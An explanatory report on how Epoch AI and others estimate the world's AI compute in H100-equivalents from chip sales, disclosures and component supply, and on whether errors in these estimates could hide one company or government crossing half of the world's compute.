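# Errors in estimates of AI compute shares, and whether a majority could be crossed unnoticed

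## What is a compute share, and what would it mean to cross a majority unnoticed?

In this report, AI compute means the total processing capacity of the AI chips in the world's data centres. Companies use these chips to train and run AI systems. Nobody counts the chips directly, so researchers estimate the total, and how it is divided among companies and countries, from chip sales, company disclosures, customs records, power use and satellite images. Estimates made by any of these methods can be wrong, which matters especially when judging whether a single company or government could come to hold more than half of the world's AI compute before anyone else noticed.

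### The unit, and what there is to divide

A plain count of chips would mislead because one new chip may do the work of several old ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation that publishes many of the public estimates, converts every chip into H100-equivalents (H100e), named after Nvidia's H100 data-centre chip. It divides the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the H100's figure. Google's TPUv7 chip can perform about 2.3 times as many as an H100, so it counts as about 2.3 H100e. For chips that cannot work at 8-bit precision, Epoch AI uses their 16-bit speed.

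Two chips with the same rated peak speed can differ in how much work they do, because memory capacity, memory bandwidth and software stability also matter. Epoch AI considers the conversion to H100e most accurate for training, where raw calculation is usually the bottleneck. A share in H100e is a share of rated capacity, so an actor could hold 52% of that and somewhat less than half of the useful capacity, or the reverse.

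By the end of 2025 chip makers had sold about 20 million H100e, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). This stock is the sum of several years' sales, so an actor's share of it can differ a lot from its share of any one year's sales. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled during 2025, so roughly 13 million of the 20 million H100e were less than a year old. Suppose a company began the year with 30% of the older 6.7 million (2 million H100e) and then bought 60% of the new chips (8 million). It would have bought more than everyone else combined that year, and would end the year with 10 million of the 20 million H100e, exactly half. Buying 60% of new chips would affect its share of the stock as much in later years, since the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, by Epoch AI's estimate.

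Some of the chips in the total were not yet running. Chip makers record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, often a firm that assembles servers, and installation in a data centre can take weeks or months more. About 16 million H100e were running at the end of 2025 if the usual delay is one quarter, or about 12 million if it is two.

### Owner, user and location

The same chip can count towards the compute shares of its owner, its user and the country where it is located. If Google owns a chip in Finland and rents it to the AI developer Anthropic, the chip counts towards Google's share by ownership, Anthropic's by use and Finland's by location.

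The amount of compute a company owns can differ greatly from the amount it uses. Google owned around 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, roughly a quarter of the world's total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). About half of Google's machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which among other things rents capacity to outside customers. Epoch AI guesses that Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, uses slightly under half of Google's compute. OpenAI owns very little compute but used about 1.7 million H100e. Even the five best-supplied AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the laboratories inside Google and Meta) probably used less than half of the world's compute between them. Epoch AI calls these usage figures more tentative than its normal work.

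The company using a set of chips can also change suddenly while the owner stays the same. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre of about 300,000 H100e that belongs to its competitor xAI.

China's share depends heavily on which compute is counted. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's compute at the end of 2025, or about a million H100e. That excludes smuggled chips and any capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and politics, includes both and estimates about 2.8 million H100e. Part of the gap may come from different dates, but much of it comes from the difference in what is counted. In November 2026, ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* still put capacity rented abroad at roughly a fifth of China's supply. "China"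 is also not a single owner in these figures. Epoch AI groups together all buyers based in the mainland, and cautions that this does not mean the Chinese government owns the compute.

Which category matters depends on the kind of control. A user decides what runs today, an owner can refuse to renew the lease, and a state can pass laws about the buildings on its territory or send in the police.

### The share as a fraction

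A compute share is one actor's stock of AI compute divided by the world's stock. Both numbers are estimates, and the share also depends on whether the world's stock includes all chips sold or only those running. OpenAI's compute, 1.7 million H100 equivalents, is 8.5% of the total sold by the end of 2025. It is about 11% of the running total if that is 16 million H100 equivalents, and about 14% if it is 12 million.

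Careful estimators attach a range to such figures. Epoch AI, for example, estimates the capacity of Google's TPUs at almost 4 million H100e, with a 90% interval from 3.1 to 4.5 million. This means Epoch believes there is a 90% chance that the true value lies in that range. It calculates its intervals by Monte Carlo simulation, repeatedly drawing the uncertain inputs at random and looking at the spread of the results.

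Suppose a chip maker has sold between 8 and 12 million H100e, and one customer bought between 20% and 30% of them, with every value in each range equally likely. A computer draws one number from each range, say 9.1 million and 27%, multiplies them to get 2.46 million, and repeats this many thousands of times. Half of the results are below about 2.5 million, which is the headline estimate. One result in twenty is below about 1.9 million and one in twenty is above about 3.2 million, so these two values mark the ends of the 90% interval. Results can be as low as 1.6 million or as high as 3.6 million, but only if both draws land at the same end of their ranges, which seldom happens if the draws are independent.

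An error in the numerator of a share usually carries over into the denominator. Suppose that Google's TPUs amount to 4.5 million H100e rather than 4 million. Google's total then rises to 5.5 million and the world total to 20.5 million, so Google's share goes from 25% to about 27%. If the TPUs amount to only 3.1 million, the share falls to about 21%. For a related reason, Epoch AI warns against comparing two companies' intervals directly. The intervals may overlap only because nobody knows exactly how many chips Nvidia sold, even though one company bought more of them than the other whatever the total was.

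### Why half

An actor crosses the majority line when its stock exceeds everyone else's combined. This is a much stricter test than having the largest stock. Google already has the largest stock, and it is about halfway to the line.

The concern about a majority share of AI compute begins with labour. Rulers have always needed soldiers, who could refuse orders, and officials, who could stall, and employers have needed workers. *Extreme power concentration*, an essay on the discussion forum LessWrong, argues that AI systems able to replace these people would remove that check and shift power to whoever controls the AI labour. It adds in a note that even freely available models need a concentrated supply of hardware to run at scale. An 80,000 Hours article, also titled *Extreme power concentration*, notes that no country now earns more than a quarter of world GDP and no company earns as much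 as 1%. Income and compute are different, but a company with a quarter of the world's AI compute has a far larger share of it than any company has of the world's income.

The threshold for this worry is one half because, until the largest holder passes it, all the others could in principle match that holder by pooling their chips. This assumes that everyone uses chips equally well. If AI systems do much of the world's research, policing and fighting, a majority holder could field more of them than all its opponents together.

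No author appears to have proposed exactly 50% as the point at which concentrated compute becomes dangerous. Writers on the subject use less precise terms and often refer to a group or a country. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, warns that a few corporations and countries "control the majority of compute infrastructure" needed for frontier AI, but the members of that group compete with one another. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), which argues for a joint project among countries other than the United States and China, treats American control of about 75% of AI compute as a strategic concern. The earlier *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) described control over computation as "fairly widely distributed", and its main concern was what governments might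 do if they centralised it, including suppressing dissent.

The main doubt about using 50% as the threshold is that nothing in particular changes there. An actor with 40% may dominate if its rivals will never pool their chips, and an actor with 60% may have rented most of its compute to its rivals. It also matters who holds the compute. In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) treat a lead in AI infrastructure for the democracies as a goal.

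The United States already has a publicly known majority of AI compute by location. About 72% of AI compute has ended up there since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. But those chips belong to many companies, and the American government does not direct what most of them do. An unnoticed crossing would have to involve a single company, or a government that controls chips rather than just having them in its territory.

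### How a crossing could go unnoticed

An actor crosses a majority unnoticed if its true share passes 50% while the estimates others rely on are still below it. This can happen even when every chip is counted and attributed to the right actor, because the estimate is noisy. For example, an actor might hold 52% while an estimator arrives at 46%, with a 90% interval from 39% to 54%. The interval contains the true share, but a reader who looks only at the 46% sees no majority. Small discrepancies like this are common. Epoch AI's newsletter gave the combined share of five large companies as about two-thirds, while Epoch AI's data page for the same finding gives 71%; rounding or a revision may explain the difference.

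Hidden or misattributed chips cause a different kind of error, which an interval may not reflect at all because a simulation varies only the inputs it is given. Epoch AI's ownership figures for China leave out smuggled chips, so no number of random draws will account for them. Epoch AI separately estimates the smuggled chips at 660,000 H100e through 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Other chips are counted in the total but may be attributed to the wrong owner. Epoch AI credits some jointly owned data centres to the technology company alone, and it groups a significant minority of the world's compute under "Other". A buyer who worked through many small firms could build up a large holding inside that category without changing the world's total.

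Correct data may also arrive too late. On 8 January 2026, Epoch AI published a world total of over 15 million H100e, as The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported. Epoch AI later estimated that the total had been about 20 million at the end of 2025, a week before that publication. It now estimates sales up to the end of September at about 16 million, which fits the January figure, so most of the gap probably comes from one missing quarter rather than an error. If the stock triples every year, it grows by almost a third each quarter. Figures that are three months old therefore omit about a quarter of the chips sold to date, and figures that are six months old omit about 42%. The omitted chips are the newest, and they would include most of the holding of an actor that had suddenly begun to buy on a huge scale.

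In Epoch AI's latest estimates, no single owner holds close to half of AI compute. Epoch derives the shares by owner from chip sales and company disclosures, and the shares by location from customs records and data on domestic production. The five companies in the second row are the hyperscalers, the largest operators of data centres.

| Actor | Share of AI compute | Counted by | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
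| Google, the largest single owner | about 25% | owner | stock at the end of 2025 |
| Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle together | 71% | owner | stock at the end of 2025 |
| United States | about 72% | location | compute added since 2022 |
| China | about 10% | location | compute added since 2022 |

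## How is the world's total estimated from chip sales?

The figure of about 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 is the sum of separate estimates for five chip designers: Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. None of the five regularly publishes how many AI chips it sells. *AI Chip Sales Documentation*, by the Epoch AI researchers You, Somala and Edelman (2025), explains how they estimate sales using methods that depend on what each company discloses. For Nvidia and AMD, they divide revenue by price. For Google, they divide what it pays its supplier, Broadcom, by an estimated price per chip. They work out Amazon's total mostly from two large data centres, and for Huawei they combine other analysts' estimates.

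### From Nvidia's revenue to a number of chips

Nvidia's chips make up over 60% of the compute in the count, so the estimate for Nvidia affects the total most. Every quarter the company reports its data-centre revenue, with separate figures for computing products and networking equipment. In the financial year to January 2025, computing products brought in $102.3 billion of the division's $115.3 billion. Epoch AI counts 95% to 99% of that computing revenue as hardware, because a little of it came from software and cloud services.

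The next step is to divide this money among chip models. Nvidia gives no regular breakdown, but its executives mention figures when they present results to investors. For instance, they said that Blackwell, the generation of chips after the H100's Hopper, brought in nearly 70% of computing revenue in the quarter to April 2025. Two quarters later, the B300, an upgraded Blackwell chip, made up two-thirds of Blackwell sales.

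Nvidia doesn't publish a price list for its Blackwell chips. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in March 2024 that a B200 would cost $30,000 to $40,000. Analysts have estimated that a rack of 72 B200s costs $2.6 million to $3.5 million, or $36,000 to $49,000 per chip. But the rack contains networking equipment, which Nvidia reports separately, and other firms assemble many racks and supply some of the parts. Epoch AI uses $33,000 to $42,000 for a B200 in such a rack, which its researchers call a "somewhat unprincipled widening" of a narrower range. They estimate that the later B300 costs 10% to 20% more.

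Dividing revenue by price gives the number of chips, and multiplying that number by each chip's rated speed gives H100e. The table below applies these steps to July through September 2025, the last complete quarter in the sales data that Epoch AI released in early 2026. It uses a typical price for each chip, and the revenue column is the number of chips multiplied by that price.

| Nvidia chip | Revenue | Price per chip | Chips sold | H100e per chip | H100e |
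|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B300 | $23.3 billion | $43,000 | 541,000 | 2.53 | 1,367,000 |
| B200 | $12.8 billion | $37,000 | 347,000 | 2.53 | 877,000 |
| H100 and H200 | $3.2 billion | $25,000 | 127,000 | 1 | 127,000 |
| H20, a weaker chip for China | $0.2 billion | $12,000 | 17,000 | 0.15 | 2,600 |
| Total | $39.5 billion | | 1,032,000 | | 2,373,000 |

If the true price of a B300 was 10% higher, at $47,300, the same revenue would mean about 492,000 chips were sold, or 9% fewer. If it was 10% lower, at $38,700, about 601,000 were sold, or 11% more. A 10% error in the prices of all four chips would move the quarter's total from 2.37 million H100e down to 2.16 million or up to 2.64 million. The error would probably not average out over time, because anyone who misjudges the price of a B300 in one quarter is likely to misjudge it in the next.

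A mistake in the mix of chip models can push the estimates of chip count and compute in opposite directions. A billion dollars buys about 40,000 H100s or 23,000 B300s, but the B300s provide as much compute as 59,000 H100s. An estimator who assumed that a billion dollars spent on H100s had gone to B300s would therefore report too few chips and too much compute.

Epoch AI's simulation varies the revenue split and the prices. For the B300 in this quarter, it gives a 90% interval of 461,000 to 638,000 chips.

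Huang has given outsiders one direct check on their estimates. In late 2025 he disclosed that Nvidia had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million Blackwell chips by October, excluding China. His slide showed 6 million Blackwells because it counted the two pieces of silicon in each chip separately. Epoch AI's model estimates 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells. Its Blackwell count is about 15% below Huang's, too large a gap to be explained by rounding. If all the missing chips were standard Blackwells, they would add nearly 1.2 million H100e, while lowering the Hopper count to 4 million would remove 0.3 million. Together, these corrections would raise the total by a little over 5% of the roughly 16 million H100e that all five designers had sold by the end of that September.

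The close match between the model's Hopper count and Nvidia's disclosure is weaker evidence than it looks, because it is partly the result of Epoch AI's adjustments. Epoch AI found a bug that had made the model use higher prices than intended, and fixing it pushed the estimate above the number of Hopper chips Nvidia had disclosed. The researchers then raised their price assumptions, which brought the count back almost to where it was before the fix.

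For AMD, even the revenue from AI chips is an estimate, because the company reports it together with revenue from ordinary server processors. Its most useful disclosure is that its AI chips earned more than $5 billion in 2024. For the third quarter of 2025, the documentation gives their share of AMD's data-centre revenue as 35% to 50% in one passage and 40% to 53% in another. AMD's sales are small enough that the difference hardly affects the world total.

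### Google, Amazon and Huawei

Google designs its TPUs for its own data centres and did not sell any to other companies before 2026, so it had no TPU sales revenue to divide. Broadcom, which has the chips made and sells them to Google, reported almost exactly $20 billion in AI semiconductor revenue for its 2025 financial year. About 65% of that, or $13 billion, came from custom AI chips. Epoch AI attributes about 90% of the $13 billion to Google, or about $12 billion. Other analysts estimate $11 billion to $13 billion.

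Epoch AI estimates the price of a TPU by adding Broadcom's profit to the production cost, which includes silicon, memory and packaging. Broadcom's gross margin is the share of the price left after production costs, so the price is the cost divided by one minus the margin. A TPU v6e costs around $1,750 to make. At a margin of 60%, which Epoch AI thinks most likely, Google would pay about $4,400 per chip, and $1 billion would buy about 229,000 chips. Epoch AI considers margins from 50% to 65% plausible. The same money would buy about 286,000 chips at a 50% margin and 200,000 at 65%.

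The mix of TPU models has been harder to estimate than their price. In January 2026, after advice from outside experts, Epoch AI changed its assumptions about how quickly Google moves production from one TPU generation to the next, and lowered its estimate of Broadcom's margins. Its estimate of TPU units rose by 5%, but its estimate of their compute rose by 36%, because it now assumed that more of the chips were newer, faster models. An estimate of 4 million H100e after that change would have been about 2.9 million before it, which is below 3.1 million, the low end of Epoch AI's current interval.

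Epoch AI starts its estimate of the number of Amazon's Trainium chips with a minimum. Two campuses built for Anthropic, in Indiana and Mississippi, held about 1.3 million Trainium2 chips at the start of 2026, according to satellite images and Amazon's statements. Amazon must have more, because Anthropic rented Trainium chips elsewhere before these campuses opened, and Amazon uses some itself.

Indirect evidence suggests an upper limit on the total number of Trainium2 chips. Amazon's revenue from renting them out grew by 150% in the quarter after the campuses started up, which implies that the campuses held over half of the rented chips. The bank Morgan Stanley had calculated from packaging capacity that Amazon would produce only 1.1 to 1.4 million Trainium2 chips in 2025, though that now looks too low. Epoch AI concludes that there were 2 to 3 million in all. For its central figure of 2.5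 million, about 1.7 million H100e, it assumes that the two campuses held roughly half.

Quarterly figures for Amazon vary widely between sources. Epoch AI's data from early 2026 put Amazon at 388,000 H100e for the last quarter of 2025, while Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*, a later chart in the same unit, shows 221,000. A revision of the underlying data may explain the difference.

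The estimate of Huawei's output depends on a judgement between conflicting reports. For 2025, the research firm SemiAnalysis projected 653,000 of Huawei's newer chip, the Ascend 910C, and 152,000 of the older 910B. The brokerage Bernstein expected 350,000 of each. The US Commerce Department put the total at just 200,000 Ascend chips, although it may have meant only those that China could make without foreign parts. Epoch AI trusts SemiAnalysis most because its work is the most detailed, and so estimates 600,000 910Cs and 200,000 910Bs. Together these equal 530,000 H100e, with an interval of 450,000 to 620,000. Bernstein's figures would equal about 390,000, well below the interval.

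### How wide the intervals are

In most of Epoch AI's intervals for a single chip in a single quarter, the high end is about twice the low end. The examples below are for the third quarter of 2025.

| Chip | Estimate (H100e) | 90% interval | High end divided by low end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B300 | 1,367,000 | 1,164,000 to 1,612,000 | 1.4 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 115,000 | 97,000 to 136,000 | 1.4 |
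| Google TPU v6e | 677,000 | 522,000 to 855,000 | 1.6 |
| AMD MI350X | 85,000 | 63,000 to 111,000 | 1.7 |
| Google TPUv7 | 119,000 | 56,000 to 183,000 | 3.3 |
| AMD MI325X | 26,000 | 11,000 to 47,000 | 4.4 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 388,000 | none published | |

The intervals tend to be wider for chips that make up a small and uncertain part of their designer's sales. For example, Google had just begun to produce the TPUv7, and demand for AMD's MI325X was weak.

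An estimate can have a narrow interval and still be unreliable. Huawei's interval is as narrow as Nvidia's, although the Nvidia estimate comes from audited revenue and the Huawei estimate from reports that contradict one another. Epoch AI warns readers not to take the Huawei intervals "too literally". *AI Chip Sales*, Epoch AI's overview of the data, expresses the most confidence in the Nvidia figures and the least in Amazon's, which have no interval in the quarterly data.

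### What the count leaves out

Epoch AI tracks only five designers, so the total excludes chips that Microsoft and Meta design for themselves, as well as those from smaller Chinese designers such as Cambricon and start-ups such as Groq. Epoch AI believes the five account for the large majority of the world's AI compute. Leaving out the other chips makes every known share slightly too large. For instance, if the missing chips totalled 1 million H100e, Google's 5 million would be just under 24% of the true total rather than 25%.

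Epoch AI's count also omits Nvidia's gaming chips, which some AI developers use, and treats sales of the L40, a cheaper data-centre chip, as zero. But the calculation still includes revenue from the L40, so Epoch AI in effect counts that revenue as sales of other chips.

The count also excludes chips that Nvidia has made but not yet sold. Nvidia held about $21 billion of inventory at the end of 2025, but that includes raw materials and half-built chips as well as finished ones, so it can't be converted directly into H100e. A B200 costs about $6,400 to make, so each $1 billion of finished B200s, valued at cost, would be about 156,000 chips, or nearly 400,000 H100e.

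Epoch AI does not subtract retired chips, which inflates its estimate of the total. AI chips probably last three to six years, and most of the stock is much newer than that. In Epoch AI's data, the tracked chips sold in 2022 and 2023 total about 1.6 million H100e. Even if their owners had scrapped all of them by the end of 2025, the world total would have been only 8% lower.

The delay between sale and operation matters more, since it may reduce the total by 4 million to 8 million H100e. Epoch AI bases its view of the delay partly on CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips. In May 2025 CoreWeave said it took about three months to install new hardware, and by late 2025 it was doing so within weeks. The full delay is longer when the chips go to a server maker first, and Epoch AI assumes several months when it estimates how many chips OpenAI uses.

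Companies can also differ in how fast they install chips. Suppose one company had bought 8 million of the 20 million H100e and was running all of them, while everyone else was two quarters behind in installing their 12 million. About 60% of the others' chips, or 7.2 million H100e, would be running. The faster company would hold 40% of the chips sold but 53% of those in operation until the others caught up.

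### A check from components

An estimate of AI chip sales implies an estimate of the parts those chips need, which only a few companies can make. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* describes this calculation for Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD. It covers the silicon wafers that manufacturers cut into processors and the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that sits in stacks beside each processor. It also covers CoWoS, the packaging process that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC uses to join the processor and memory into one unit.

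The calculation multiplies the estimated number of chips by what each chip needs. An H200, for example, has 141 gigabytes of HBM, which costs roughly $10 to $20 per gigabyte, so a million H200s would need $1.4 billion to $2.8 billion of memory. The calculation for wafers also depends on how many processors fit on each wafer and how many of those work. Epoch AI then adds the parts inside unsold and unfinished chips. It dates wafers to 12 weeks before the chips were sold, and memory and packaging to 8 weeks before, because that is roughly when factories used them.

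Finally, Epoch AI subtracts these needs from the estimated world supply. If the chips needed more parts than the world produced, either the chip count is too high or the supply estimate is too low. For 2025, Epoch AI puts the probability of such a shortfall at about 0% for packaging and 5% for HBM. Its annual figures also agree with those of several outside analysts, including JP Morgan and TrendForce.

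This is good evidence that the chip estimates are not wildly too high. It is less useful for finding chips that Epoch AI has missed, because the leftover supply has many other possible uses. Apple and Qualcomm use advanced wafers for their own processors, and some packaging capacity may have gone unused. About 38% of the HBM supply was left over at the end of 2024, which fits reports that Chinese companies were stockpiling memory before American export controls took effect. The section on undisclosed government holdings covers whether the leftover supply could conceal a large stock of finished chips.

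### How the unit changes the shares

All the figures so far count 8-bit operations per second. Epoch AI argues that counting at another precision would rarely change how chips compare, since halving the number of bits usually about doubles the operations a chip can do per second. Measuring something other than raw calculation can change the comparison much more.

In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced its Inference Performance Index, which rates chips by how well they run trained AI models. The index accounts for memory and the speed of communication between chips. One version measures the work of AI agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's capacity grew 4.6 times in a year by that measure, while its 8-bit compute grew only 2.6 times.

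If both figures describe the total stock, new chips must provide much more agent capacity per H100e than old ones. Suppose the stock began the year at 100 units on both measures and ended it at 260 units of 8-bit compute and 460 units of agent capacity. The new chips then added 160 units of compute and 360 of agent capacity. A company that started with nothing and bought 70% of these chips would end the year with 43% of the world's compute but 55% of its agent capacity. Someone who looked only at H100e would not know that the company had crossed a majority in agent capacity.

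### The latest total and its growth

Epoch AI's most recent published estimate of the total is about 20 million H100e at the end of 2025. According to Voronoi, the five designers shipped about 4.5 million H100e in the last quarter of that year, of which Nvidia's chips made up 65.5% and Google's about 22%.

In early 2026 Epoch AI estimated from all its data since 2022 that compute was growing 3.3 times a year. In October 2026 it gave a lower estimate of about 2.5 times a year since 2024. At that rate the compute sold each quarter doubles every nine months, whereas in 2023 it grew roughly sixfold as companies rushed to buy the new H100. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a pause before sales of Rubin, Nvidia's next generation of chips, which had not appeared in Nvidia's revenue by July 2026.

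Two simple extrapolations give a total of about 42 million H100e by the end of September 2026. One takes the 16 million sold by September 2025 and multiplies it by 2.6, the latest annual growth. The other starts with the 20 million at the end of 2025 and adds sales for the next three quarters, assuming that quarterly sales grow from 4.5 million at a rate of 2.5 times a year. Because the two share much of the same data, their close agreement does not rule out a common error. The second calculation implies sales of about 9 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped TPUs equal to 2 million H100e in that quarter, twice as much as in the previous one. That would be about 22% of the quarter's sales, almost the same as Google's share at the end of 2025.

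## How are chips assigned to companies, countries and renters?

After adding up the five designers' sales, Epoch AI works out who has the chips. Google kept all its TPUs until 2026 and Amazon keeps its Trainium chips, so Epoch AI assigns both to their designers. It assigns Huawei's chips to China as a whole, because customers in most other countries can buy faster American chips and might face American penalties for buying Huawei's. Nvidia's chips make up more than 13 million of the world's 20 million H100e. They are much harder to assign, because Nvidia often sells them through server makers such as Foxconn and Dell rather than directly to the companies that will own them.

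### How Epoch AI divides Nvidia's sales

Nvidia regularly tells investors what share of its data-centre revenue came from its largest customers. That share has been close to 50% since 2024, but Nvidia has changed which customers it includes. For the quarter to July 2025, it attributed about half to "large cloud service providers", which Epoch AI takes to mean Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. For the quarter to January 2026, it attributed slightly over half to "hyperscalers", a group that also includes Meta. Meta buys perhaps 13% of Nvidia's AI hardware, so if the first four companies accounted for half of revenue in the earlier quarter, all five accounted for about 60%. Epoch AI uses 53% for the later quarter, which implies a clear fall in the five companies' share even though the figure Nvidia reported barely changed.

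These percentages are estimates. When Nvidia sells to a server maker, it infers the final customer from purchase orders, product specifications and its own sales records. For example, it estimated that 76% of its data-centre revenue from customers based in Taiwan ultimately came from end customers in the United States and Europe.

To divide the total among the hyperscalers, Epoch AI starts from two outside estimates. Analysts at Bloomberg estimated each company's share of Nvidia's revenue. The research firm Omdia estimated the number of chips bought, putting Microsoft's 2024 purchases at 485,000 and Meta's at 224,000. Epoch AI converts Omdia's counts into shares of revenue by assuming that the five hyperscalers together made up 45%, a figure it chose to fit Bloomberg's. Since this makes the totals match, only the agreement on proportions is evidence for the estimates. Microsoft bought 2.0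 times as much as Meta by Bloomberg's figures and 2.2 times as much by Omdia's.

Nvidia's total revenue includes sales of gaming chips, which hyperscalers have little reason to buy. Data-centre products brought in about 88% of revenue in 2024, so dividing a hyperscaler's share of total revenue by 0.88 gives its share of data-centre revenue. The table shows the whole calculation for Microsoft and Meta.

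| Step | Microsoft | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg, share of Nvidia's total revenue | 19% | 9.3% |
| Omdia, converted to the same measure | 18% | 8.4% |
| Figure that Epoch AI adopts | 19% | 9.5% |
| Share of data-centre revenue through 2024 | 21% | 11% |
| Share of data-centre revenue used for most of 2025 | 21% | 13% |

The analysts' figures end in January 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia shipped almost three times as much compute in 2025 as in 2024. To check whether the old shares still held, Epoch AI compared them with the companies' capital spending (on buildings and equipment). Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025 was roughly $200 billion. If Meta had still accounted for 11%, it would have paid Nvidia about $22 billion, or some 30% of its $72 billion in capital spending. That would have been a slightly smaller proportion than in 2024, which seems wrong for a company spending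 more and more on AI. At 13%, the payment would have been $26 billion, or 36% of capital spending, so Epoch AI raised Meta's share.

This check is loose because nobody outside Meta knows the right proportion. Epoch AI also worked in the other direction, estimating each company's Nvidia purchases from its capital spending, and got 11% for Meta and 18% for Microsoft. If the 18% figure were right for all Nvidia chips sold since 2022, Microsoft's estimated holdings would fall by about 400,000 H100e, which is only 2% of the world's total.

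The shares of the five companies also have to add up to what Nvidia discloses, which limits how wrong any one of them can be. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon and Google each had about 9% in 2025 and Oracle 7% to 8%. It thinks Amazon's or Google's true share is unlikely to have been as low as 5%, because both placed large orders for Blackwell chips. It also thinks 15% is unlikely for either, because that would leave too little for Microsoft and Meta. Oracle's largest project, a data centre in Abilene, Texas, that serves OpenAI, provides a partial check on Oracle's share. A share of 7% to 8% means that Oracle bought just over 500,000 H100e in the first three quarters of 2025. Abilene had about 250,000 installed by September, or about half of those purchases, which is plausible for Oracle's largest site.

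Press reports of individual purchases can be less reliable than these calculations. The Financial Times reported that Oracle would spend $40 billion on 400,000 chips for Abilene. At the usual price of less than $50,000 per chip, including the rack and networking, that many chips would cost about $20 billion. An estimator who converted the reported spending into chips would get about twice the reported number.

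### The discount for large buyers

Large buyers pay less per chip, so their share of revenue slightly understates their share of chips. The research firm SemiAnalysis reports that hyperscalers pay about 5% to 10% less for servers than smaller cloud companies. If hyperscalers buy a fraction *h* of the chips at a discount *d* to what other buyers pay, each dollar they spend buys (1 − *hd*) / (1 − *d*) times as many chips as it would at the average price.

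If the full price is $40,000 and hyperscalers buy half of the chips at a 10% discount, they pay $36,000 per chip and the average price across all buyers is $38,000. A billion dollars then buys 27,800 chips at the discounted price and 26,300 at the average price, a ratio of 1.06. With a 5% discount, the ratio is 1.03. Epoch AI multiplies its hyperscaler chip counts by this ratio.

A correction this small could change whether a customer near 50% appears to have a majority. If only one customer received a 10% discount and it bought half of Nvidia's chips, it would account for 47.4% of Nvidia's revenue, so an estimate based on revenue alone would put its share below half.

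### What is in "Other"

The five hyperscalers own around 60% of all Nvidia compute. Epoch AI also counts xAI, China and CoreWeave separately. CoreWeave is the largest of the "neoclouds", newer and smaller cloud companies that mostly rent out AI chips. Epoch AI estimates xAI's holding from its data centres (about 550,000 H100e at the end of 2025) and China's from the chips that Nvidia officially sold there (about 400,000).

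CoreWeave is publicly traded and discloses more than most owners, so Epoch AI can estimate its holding at 852,000 H100e with a 90% interval of only 811,000 to 866,000. Renting out the installed chips at typical prices would have earned about $4.9 billion in 2025, close to CoreWeave's actual revenue of $5.1 billion.

Epoch AI places nearly all of the remaining Nvidia compute, roughly a quarter of the total, in "Other". That is about 3.3 million H100e, or a sixth of the world's total compute. Smaller neoclouds such as Nebius, Nscale and Lambda may own most of it. There are dozens of these companies, and no public source lists what each one has. Other holders include companies that buy their own chips for privacy or control, and research organisations such as the American national laboratories. Epoch AI's charts also include Tesla in "Other", even though Tesla told investors that it had 120,000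 H100e for training in September 2025.

Part of "Other" is "sovereign AI", Nvidia's marketing term for projects that foreign governments support to strengthen their own countries' AI. These projects brought in about 15% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025, mostly from customers in Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and Britain. Companies rather than governments seem to own most of the chips. A government that supports a project may still influence who uses its chips, and the ownership data do not record this.

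"Other" is a remainder, so errors in the rest of the categories carry over into it. If Epoch AI assigns too many Nvidia chips to Microsoft, "Other" becomes too small by the same amount. If a smuggler buys through a small Asian cloud company, the chips probably appear in "Other" as that company's property. Even a single secret buyer who owned every chip in "Other" at the end of 2025 would have had only about a sixth of the world's compute.

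### The correction of April 2026

On 15 April 2026, nine days after it introduced the ownership data, Epoch AI (2026) corrected an error in it. Epoch calculates "Other" by subtracting the holdings of named companies from Nvidia's total, but it had not properly subtracted Oracle's, so it counted Oracle's chips both under Oracle's name and in "Other". This inflated both "Other" and the world total by around 1 million H100e, or about 5%.

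The correction explains why the five hyperscalers' share rose from about two-thirds in Epoch AI's newsletter to 71% on its data page, even though they had bought no chips in between. Their 14.2 million H100e is 71% of the corrected total of 20 million, but 67.6% of the inflated total of 21 million.

The figure for the start of 2024 also rose by one-twentieth, from about 60% to 63%. The dates also fit, since Epoch AI lists the data page under 14 April, the day before the correction, with a title that still refers to "over two-thirds".

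The same mistake could hide a majority. Suppose one company owned 10.4 million of the 20 million H100e, or 52%. If another company's 1 million H100e were counted twice, the first company's share would appear to be 49.5%. A Monte Carlo simulation would repeat the mistake in every draw. Comparing the total with Epoch AI's separate sales data could have exposed the mistake, since the two totals should have been equal but differed by 1 million H100e until the correction.

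### When several companies share a data centre

Epoch AI assigns ownership informally because it wants to know which companies control compute, and it warns against using its figures for financial analysis. For example, it credits all of the Colossus 2 data centre to xAI, although outside investors own part of it. Some companies also pledge chips as security for loans, so a lender could have a claim on them if the borrower ran out of money.

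At Abilene the roles are divided even further. Crusoe and Blue Owl own or partly own the site, Oracle reportedly buys all the chips, and OpenAI uses them. Epoch AI assigns the chips to Oracle, and knows of no stake OpenAI holds in the site. This makes sense if the question is who could refuse to renew OpenAI's lease. But an investor or lender with the right to replace the operator could matter more in a crisis, and a count of chips doesn't cover such contracts.

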